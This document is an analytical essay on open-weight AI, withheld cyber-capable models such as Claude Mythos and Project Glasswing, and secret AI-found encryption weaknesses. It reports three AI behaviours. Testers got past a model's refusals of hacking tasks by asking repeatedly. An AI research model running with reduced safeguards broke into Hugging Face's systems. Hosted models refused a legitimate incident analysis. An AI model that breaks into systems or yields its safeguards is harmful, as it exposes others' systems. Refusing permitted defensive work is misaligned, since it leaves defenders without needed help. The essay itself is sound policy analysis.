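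He does not think downloadable models are enough. He wants a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders pool money, talent and compute so that scientists can do advanced work outside the big labs. He concedes that it could not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to ideas those labs overlook. Someone would also have to decide who can use the commons' computers. A public body might decide this more openly than a company does, but it would still control access.

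Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a broader case for open technology in *I support it only if it's open source*, covering medicine, cars and space travel as well as software. He argues that open technology lets people anywhere become producers as well as customers, that they can check what they have been given, and that no manufacturer can disable it later. He doubts that trustworthy gatekeepers exist. One of his examples is the Soviet biological weapons programme, about which even a 1990 memo to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was incomplete. He adds that national governments may want fair access among their own citizens, but nobody powerful is responsible for ensuring it between countries.

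One objection is that some technologies are too dangerous to share. Buterin replies that if people would accept a technology only under the control of gatekeepers, it may be better not to build it. His short list of things he would not push forward includes superintelligent AI, weapons and research that makes viruses more dangerous, so his essay is weak support for publishing the weights of the most powerful models. He also wants developers to share the process behind a product, which most open-weight developers do not do. A single company or country can't follow his advice not to build a technology, because its rivals may build it anyway.

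The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that attempts to stop AI from spreading would give the state more and more control. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs hard-to-get material such as enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are public and a determined state can match the leaders within months. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, and perhaps even the movement of researchers, and it would end up deciding what people may publish.

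They prefer resilience, their term for making society better at withstanding attacks, whoever carries them out. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people to report software flaws. They argue that restrictions can fail all at once if a technical advance makes powerful models cheap to train.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument has weak points. The most advanced chips are a physical bottleneck of a sort, at least for training the largest models and running thousands of copies. A delay of a few months can be useful if defenders use it well, and the two accept that government testing before release might give defenders that time. They also admit that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the American government is not good at providing them. If it doesn't provide them, the choice may be between an imperfect restriction and very little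 protection.

People under repressive governments may gain the most from a tool that nobody can switch off. A December 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, presents open weights as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarian rule. An activist with a private copy does not have to send questions to a company that might pass them to the police. But the police can download the same model, and they can probably afford to run many more copies.

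### Who depends on the giver?

Closed models also make customers dependent on their providers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) says three providers account for roughly 88 percent of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces. Its author, who works for the AI company Reflection, recommends open weights as the remedy. An open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) likewise promises Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". Microsoft rents out computing power, so it could profit if more people need machines to run open models.

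Critics reply that users of open weights depend on the few companies that release them. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopted them uncritically, it would only replace one dependency with another. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares Chinese AI companies' approach to how Huawei sold telephone networks abroad. The AI companies give the weights away, sell the products and services around them, and "own the dependency".

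The best answer to the critics is that a downloaded model keeps working. If Moonshot shut down tomorrow, people could keep using and adapting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas customers of a closed lab that shut down would lose access to its models. A free model also gives people an alternative when they negotiate with closed labs. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed one and scored only three points lower on a general index.

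A downloaded model loses value as newer ones appear, and only the developer can decide whether to release the next one. A government can't recall models people already have, but it may be able to stop its own companies from releasing new ones. The Washington think tank CNAS reported in October 2026 that the Chinese government had announced draft export controls, which might signal a move away from open weights. Mozilla notes that US officials debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it.

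### Attackers can download too

The developer of an open model can't watch for misuse or ban accounts, as a closed lab can, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. AISI's testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro. It refused hacking tasks only occasionally, and they got past those refusals by asking again a few times.

In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that an attacker could use an open model, GLM-5.3, to exploit flaws in the web browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish repairs to its code before ordinary users receive the update, so for a while anyone can study a repair to find the flaw behind it. Epoch's researchers used the model to turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

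In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends open models. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a closed model so good at finding software flaws that some people expected disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, yet more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of new harm. He wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked. He points out that in the Firefox case, an attacker who had found the flaw would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

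Soon after Lambert first made this argument, a wave of serious software flaws came to light, and people began to call it Black October. He largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. A few weeks without known attacks were not strong evidence, because criminals need time to plan an attack and victims may not notice it for months.

Limited access to compute gives some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues think the largest open models are dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced attackers, because others lack the machines and expertise to run and retrain them. Three of the contributors work for Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, so the company has an interest in this conclusion. But the Firefox attacks suggest that a few thousand dollars can already be enough for some kinds of harm.

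Pilz and colleagues hope the biggest AI companies will use their better models and greater compute to defend everyone else. This could work for software, where a company with thousands of AI agents can find and repair flaws before a weaker attacker finds them. It may not work in biology, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker one helped to design. This defense would also leave the public relying on the few companies whose power open models are supposed to limit.

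Lambert now doubts that "fine" is the right word for what is coming. He expects an expensive change in how people work with software, which large technology companies can afford more easily than the schools, hospitals and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan list among the least protected.

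## Who is delayed when a dangerous AI capability is withheld?

Schools, hospitals and small agencies need time to prepare for attackers with better AI, and a developer can try to give them that time by withholding a dangerous model. The delay helps only if attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere and if somebody uses the time to build defences.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined both conditions for scientific research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). Publishing a result does little for attackers who would have discovered or stolen it anyway, or who could not understand or apply it. It helps most the attackers who can use the result but could not have found it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". In 1945, most governments were below this zone for the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union was near the top of it.

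Publication helps defenders if a fix exists, if they have the skill to find it, and if they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a programmer can write a patch (a correction to the code) and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own work. If a paper makes it easier to imitate someone's voice, nobody can send listeners a patch that makes them harder to fool. Even in software, weaknesses in encryption can linger for years, as the weak export keys of the 1990s did in some browsers. The same could happen with the encryption weaknesses that AI companies found and withheld in 2026.

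### Two groups waiting for a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns these conditions into a mathematical model. Suppose a lab has an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws, and keeps it private. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, want it, and so do defenders, a scattered population that includes the people who maintain widely used software. Either group may eventually get a substitute by stealing the weights, training its own model on the private one's answers, buying access through an intermediary, or waiting for a rival to release something as good. Both groups can also download open-weight models as a substitute, though these trail the best closed models by some months.

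Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding an adequate substitute is the same every day until it succeeds. If adversaries find one at a rate of *S* per year and defenders at a rate of *D*, their average waits are 1/*S* and 1/*D* years. In the baseline, *S* is 0.95 and *D* is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

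The model also gives less weight to access in the distant future. At the baseline discount rate, *r* = 0.35, a day of access a year from now counts about 70 percent as much as a day of access today. Having the model from today onwards is then worth 1/*r*, or 2.86 discounted years. A group that has to wait gets less, and averaging over every possible length of wait gives

$$\text{discounted access} = \frac{\text{rate}}{r \times (\text{rate} + r)}$$

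For the adversaries this is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09. For the defenders it is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. When the model is withheld, the defenders therefore lose more access (0.95 discounted years) than the adversaries do (0.77).

Under the formula, the group that finds substitutes faster always has more access, so restriction favours adversaries whenever they are faster than defenders. Defenders could be faster instead, for instance if trusted companies could buy a rival's product and criminals could not. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2. After a year, 82 percent of adversaries would still lack the capability, compared with 22 percent of defenders. Releasing the AI model at the start would therefore have raised the share with access almost four times as much among adversaries as among defenders.

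### Why faster adversaries do not settle the matter

Comparing defenders with adversaries leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have neither the money nor the skill to steal a model or build one. Restriction may keep the capability from them almost indefinitely, so the lab may still have reason to withhold the weights even if the baseline is right and restriction delays defenders more than adversaries. Immediate release would raise the chance of having the capability after one year by 39 percentage points for adversaries, 50 for defenders and nearly 100 for opportunists. Each opportunist may do little damage, but there could be a great many of them.

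Commey also counts a one-time loss from publishing weights, because a lab that withholds a model by mistake can still release it next year but can't undo a mistaken release.

The capability may also be more useful to one side. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to the adversaries. Release then adds slightly more to the adversaries' expected capability after a year than to the defenders' (0.68 against 0.61).

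Safeguards built into a downloadable AI model may stop a casual adversary, though a sophisticated one can presumably strip them out. They also hinder some legitimate security work.

With the baseline numbers, restriction gives adversaries the advantage in access, but a defender-first window still ranks slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. In such a window, the lab gives selected defenders the model for a while and then publishes it. Permanent control ranks a clear third, and release with minimal restrictions ranks last. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but that length is not a recommendation because Commey had capped the window at two years.

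### What a head start is worth

Having the model does not protect anyone by itself. The selected defenders have to find flaws with it, repair them and get the repairs installed. Suppose they finish at a rate of *m* per year, and the window lasts *t* years. They gain a real head start only if they finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

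$$\frac{m}{m+S} \times \left(1 - e^{-(m+S)t}\right)$$

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

If *m* = 0.5, defenders need two years on average, and if *S* = 4, adversaries need three months. With a one-year window, the first part is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989, so the head start succeeds about 11 percent of the time. A two-year window would hardly help, because even an unlimited one succeeds only one time in nine. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the chance to about 20 percent. With Commey's baseline values, the selected defenders take about five months and adversaries take 13 months, and a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

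A lab that announces a year of early access has therefore said very little about how much protection that access will provide. The formula overstates the protection by assuming that every repair works and that none of the selected defenders leaks the model. It also understates the protection by leaving out defenders outside the programme who find a substitute for the model during the window.

### Which policy wins, and how often?

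Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including how fast each group finds substitutes, how much casual misuse there is and how much society gains from wider access. The table shows how often each policy performed best with the main input ranges and with wider ones.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
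| Defender-first window, then public release | 31.3% | about 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate open weights, minimally restricted | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Open weights with safeguards won more than twice as often as controlled access under the main ranges, but the two won almost equally often under the wider ranges. When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access won in only 7.7 percent of settings and minimally restricted weights in 0.5 percent. These shares count settings that one researcher chose, and nobody knows which of them resemble the real world, so they are not probabilities.

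The direction of the effects is more informative. Controlled access came out best in 2.5 percent of the settings with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent of those with the most. Its share fell from 25.3 to 12.9 percent as adversaries found substitutes faster, and from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as Commey raised the assumed wider benefits of release, such as privacy, competition and local control. Two people who agree about every security risk could therefore still disagree about release if one worries more about depending on a few companies.

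The model treats the two groups' waits as independent, but a rival's open-weight release reaches everybody on the same day. Allowing for this would not change the average access figures, but it would shorten the periods when only one group has the capability. Defenders may also lack the machines to run an AI model they have downloaded. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which a state agency can get much more easily than a volunteer who maintains a free program. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured and that a serious decision would require, starting with how long each group takes to find a substitute.

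### Mythos Preview and its chosen users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, instead of releasing it to the public, offered it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company wrote in its launch statement, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, that AI models could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

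Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it, and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

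Anthropic explained its caution in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May. It wrote that no AI developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It also expected many companies to develop similar models soon, and feared that one of them would release its model without safeguards. In Commey's terms, Anthropic was predicting a lot of opportunistic misuse and a fairly short wait for substitutes. The expected misuse favours restriction, but the short wait means that defenders have to work quickly.

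Opinions on the restriction differed from the start. On the day of the launch, the software developer Simon Willison published *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit thread in which contributors asked whether the restriction was hype or marketing, and recalled that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 after 264 days. The comparison is a fair warning about companies' announcements, but it is little evidence about Mythos, which outsiders have tested. By May the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

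According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 had them. That number understates the programme's reach, since a repair by Microsoft or Apple protects many people outside it, but it shows how few could use Mythos on their own systems.

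### Thousands found, hundreds fixed

Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

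These companies own the code they were checking and employ people to repair it. Outsiders can't see most of the results. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch their own software, nothing appears in Anthropic's public records. Those records cover another part of the effort, in which Anthropic scans open-source projects and reports flaws to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. The table compares the figures for May, most of them preserved in a mailing-list post (Openwall, 2026), with those published on Anthropic's dashboard in November (Anthropic, 2026).

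| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count from the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied. The larger number is probably more accurate, but it is only about one in eight of the flaws reported. Anthropic adds that a released patch may not be widely installed.

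Most of the delay comes from people checking the model's work. Six outside security firms reproduce each possible flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 94 percent of those as real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human capacity as the company's bottleneck. Anthropic had begun sending some reports without the outside check, including thousands to maintainers who had asked to see everything, and in October it let maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. This moves the work to maintainers, who have little time for it, and some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

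Commey's formula gives a rough idea of how this race was going. If all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, which is a generous assumption, maintainers patched 39 percent of those flaws in the next five months or so, a rate of about 1.1 a year. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If adversaries had to wait that long, *S* would be between 1 and 2, and even with an unlimited window, defenders would have only about a 35 to 50 percent chance of fixing a given flaw in time. The real repair rate could be lower, because some of the patches were surely for later reports, or higher, because some of the early reports turned out to be duplicates. The calculation also leaves out flaws that nobody had yet reported.

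AI could speed up the repairs as well. In three weeks, companies used another Anthropic model, through a product called Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of this to the companies fixing their own code and not having to go through volunteers. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models on harder cases, six serious and complicated flaws, under various conditions. The models seldom produced a complete repair. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. The sample was small and the researchers chose difficult flaws, but skilled people are scarcest for repairs like these.

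Governments and companies have started to treat fixing flaws as the problem. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found by AI and passes them to whoever can fix them. Gold Eagle has not published repair times. In August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter about using what they called the "defenders' window". The letter asked leading AI companies to give the defenders of critical infrastructure money and training as well as access, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*.

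### The critics' count

Glasswing's most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found that between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its total but marked only 15 more as fixed. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ends the article with an advertisement for its products, which may explain the tone, though the figures match Anthropic's.

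Some of the flaws are less serious than Claude rated them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided.

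Anthropic's 94 percent rate of valid findings may conflict with this less than it seems to. The rate covers only findings that outside firms had checked, and it counts a real bug as valid even if the maintainer already knew about it or does not intend to fix it. We can infer very little from it about the unchecked reports.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number could also be low because defenders had a head start and repaired the flaws before attackers could use them. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how often attackers exploit similar flaws that nobody repaired early.

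Garrity's point about duplicates is weaker. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and Garrity linked this to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Elsewhere in the ledger, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of independent discovery. In June VulnCheck also described how the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic's report arrived.

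A backlog of unreported flaws is dangerous because if a friendly company can independently find the same flaw a few months later, so can a hostile one. Anthropic holds a list of roughly 30,000 possible flaws that it has not reported. Many may be false or trivial, but the users and maintainers of the affected software can't protect themselves against the real ones without knowing what they are. Someone who stole the list would have these leads without needing Mythos to find them.

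More careful checking can produce fewer findings and more repairs. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search that checks every finding and attaches evidence before any maintainer sees it. It has found and reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. Nobody knows whether this approach would work for tens of thousands of flaws. Curl has received so many reports that, since late October, its maintainers have accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too.

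Commey observes that controlled access protects a lab's subscription income and keeps customers dependent on it, whether or not it improves security. A lab may therefore restrict a model for longer than is good for everyone else. Commey adds that a company can also be tempted to give a model away, because it can gain from doing so while the misuse harms other people. Anthropic extended access over time and spent heavily on credits, which suggests that income was not its only motive, but the credits also brought in some of the world's largest companies as users.

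### When the defender is the one refused

The exclusive period seems to have lasted about six months. Lambert judged that by October the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was roughly as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws. Attackers and defenders could download GLM-5.3 on the same terms. By then, maintainers had patched only a small part of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

In Commey's model, the window ends with open weights, but Anthropic kept the weights and sold access to a model with safeguards. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the company released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations, and describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company merged Glasswing and a related programme into three levels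 of access in October. Controlling access lets the company withdraw the model from anyone who misuses it, but it also makes defenders depend on the company's judgment of what counts as misuse.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, was investigating an AI agent's break-in to some of its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to go through more than 17,000 records of the agent's actions. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack material. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines, so the records never left the company. OpenAI later traced the break-in to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

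Commey cautions that nobody has reported a controlled comparison, or estimated how often hosted models refuse such work or how long it takes to get a refusal overridden. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a vetted model ready on their own machines before they need one. It did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

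## Who gains when AI-found weaknesses in encryption are kept secret?

If someone finds a shortcut through the mathematical problem that makes a type of encryption hard to break, its users have to replace it, because nobody can patch the mathematics as they would a faulty program. In 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic published several that had no practical effect on systems in use. Both companies also found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on now, and kept the details secret.

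### The published attacks

Engineers may one day build quantum computers large enough to break most of today's public-key encryption. Post-quantum cryptography replaces it with methods that run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses standard methods through public contests, in which anyone can try to break the candidates.

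HAWK, a candidate method for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that cut HAWK's key strength roughly in half. The work took about 60 hours and cost $100,000, and the researcher guiding it was not an expert in this type of cryptography. The paper also reported an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the full version of AES remained unbroken.

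Anthropic disclosed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies of the research with the US government and industry. The company also wrote that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, these about lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie NIST's main post-quantum standards. It had shared the results two weeks earlier with several outside cryptographers, who responded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. But the group expected others to improve the attack, and recommended that NIST approve more methods that rely on different mathematics.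 The group still advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards.

### A warning without details

Two days later, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up that move. It explained that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), but did not say which systems. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call to upgrade.

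The missing details confused even specialists. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) understandably but wrongly linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms. He would not name them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

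The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Faisal also cites a report by The Information that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break encryption, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". It is not clear whether Chen was responding to the NSA or acting independently.

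On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly reported them to the US government, and had then consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries, and they announced no pause.

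On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) added Axios's own reporting in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He wrote that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them did. He also wrote that Google, among other companies, had reported rapid progress, though to a lesser extent. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

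*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it was not slowing AI. An agency could ask two companies to stop one line of research without slowing AI as a whole, so this statement does not settle whether the NSA requested a pause. The claim that it did still rests on anonymous sources, though two news organisations have now reported it.

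### Who knew what

By 5 December, knowledge of the weaknesses had spread very unevenly.

| Group | What it knew | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings and methods | Replace the affected encryption first, and study the weaknesses further |
| US government | What the labs had reported | Protect its own systems, choose whom to brief, and influence what the public heard |
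| Britain's cyber agency and Cloudflare | Some details, in confidence | Prepare their own systems and advise others |
| Everyone else | That weaknesses exist in encryption now in use | Replace all older public-key encryption, or wait for suppliers to do it |

Neither company has said whether its reports to the government included the full methods, or whether both companies found the same weaknesses.

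The public learned who had found the weaknesses, but little about how serious they were. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key encryption. But two people familiar with the findings had told the Financial Times that the standard version of RSA was safe. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, tried to work out the secret from what officials had left unsaid, as Flerov had with the missing physics papers. He guessed from the wording of the NSA's advice that common elliptic-curve systems were most at risk.

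A bank that knows which systems are weak can replace those first. Without that knowledge, an organization has to treat every old system as equally urgent, which a small hospital may not be able to afford. The companies that know the most are hurrying. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected. The deadline for US federal agencies is 2030. Britain's cyber agency also knows something about the discovery but has kept its timetable, under which the most important systems should move by the end of 2030, so the labs' haste doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is close.

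Most people will never choose their own encryption, so whether their suppliers act matters more than whether they can judge the risk themselves. Whitehouse said that post-quantum methods already protect about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and update their devices will get the protection automatically. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. People whose equipment nobody updates are in the worst position.

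Even a vague warning can prompt people to protect themselves. Within hours of the NSA's announcement, the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive for almost 17 years moved 50 coins from each, worth about $10 million in total, to a newer type of address. The timing may be a coincidence, but the owners did not need to know anything about the attack to make the move. Other holders sold their bitcoin. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell sharply that week and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Anyone briefed beforehand could have profited from these price changes, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

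### Messages that someone has already recorded

Changing encryption protects future messages, but not those an eavesdropper has already recorded. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in the hope of reading it later.

Suppose a clinic sends a genetic test result that the patient wants to keep private for 30 years, and a foreign agency records the encrypted file. If the agency learns to break the encryption five years later, it can read the result for the remaining 25, even if the clinic changed its encryption a week after sending the file.

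Weaknesses in encryption differ from most of the software flaws in Project Glasswing because they can still do harm after everyone has installed a fix. Publishing an ordinary flaw does little harm once everyone has patched it, so a period of giving defenders early access can end in public release. A method for breaking old encryption would still work on traffic recorded before everyone moved to the new standards, so the case for keeping it secret could last for decades.

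The greatest advantage would go to whoever has both a large store of recorded encrypted messages and the compute to decrypt them, which probably means a few intelligence agencies. The NSA is one of them, since it reads foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. By urging organisations to switch encryption, it gave up some future chances to eavesdrop, which is evidence that it put defence first in this case. But the warning did not stop the NSA or any other agency from using what it had already collected. Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA intends to do so.

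Other countries depend on what the US government chooses to share. Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels, but governments without that access may have learned of it from the news. Those governments can adopt NIST's standards for free, but they have to trust an American code-breaking agency and two American companies that the new methods do not have the same secret weaknesses. Some may hesitate, especially if they remember that American companies could once sell them only weakened encryption.

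The announcement may also have helped rivals of the United States. They learned from it that AI had found a real weakness in encryption now in use, so a search of their own was more likely to succeed. The cost of the HAWK attack suggests that such a search need not be expensive for a lab with a comparable model, though finding a weakness is easier than using it to read messages. GCHQ gave away much less by keeping its discovery of public-key cryptography secret, but the public got no benefit from that discovery as a result.

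### Why designers want their ciphers attacked

Nobody has proved that today's public-key encryption is hard to break. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Without a proof, the best evidence that a cipher is safe is that many skilled people have tried to break it and failed.

Designers publish how their ciphers work and keep only the keys secret. This gives attackers more to work with, but it also lets people with no stake in a cipher look for mistakes that its designers missed. Public review has eliminated several bad candidates from the NIST contests, including SIKE, which researchers broke in an hour on a laptop. If a government had adopted SIKE in secret, an enemy might have been the first to find the flaw.

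Open testing of a cipher works only if people who find weaknesses report them. If nineteen teams report that their attacks failed, while a twentieth finds a serious weakness and tells nobody, the public record shows only the failures and people trust the cipher more than they should. Private testing can still protect the tester, but it leaves everyone else with a misleading record.

The warning of 2 December partly corrected the record by revealing that attacks on some cipher had succeeded. But outsiders don't know which one, so they have reason to doubt several that may be sound. They also can't check the discovery. Anthropic needed two researchers and nearly a month to gain confidence in its July result on AES, even though Mythos had found the attack in about a week. Fewer people can check a secret finding, so mistakes in it are more likely to go unnoticed. In this case, though, the British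 agency has said the discovery is valid.

### Keeping the method, or stopping the research

The argument for withholding the methods is strong. Defenders don't need to know how an attack works to replace the encryption it threatens, and the replacements already exist. Attackers gain much more from those details. Replacing encryption takes years, partly because some old equipment can't accept updates, so publishing now would expose everyone who hasn't finished switching.

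The argument for hiding which systems are affected is weaker. Publishing their names would help a hospital decide what to replace first, but it would also show a rival's researchers where to look. The right choice depends on how much the names would narrow the search, which only people who know the secret can judge.

The case for pausing research also depends on the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A working attack is far more useful to a thief than knowledge of the weakness alone, so a lab that stops after finding the weakness leaves less to steal and can still warn people.

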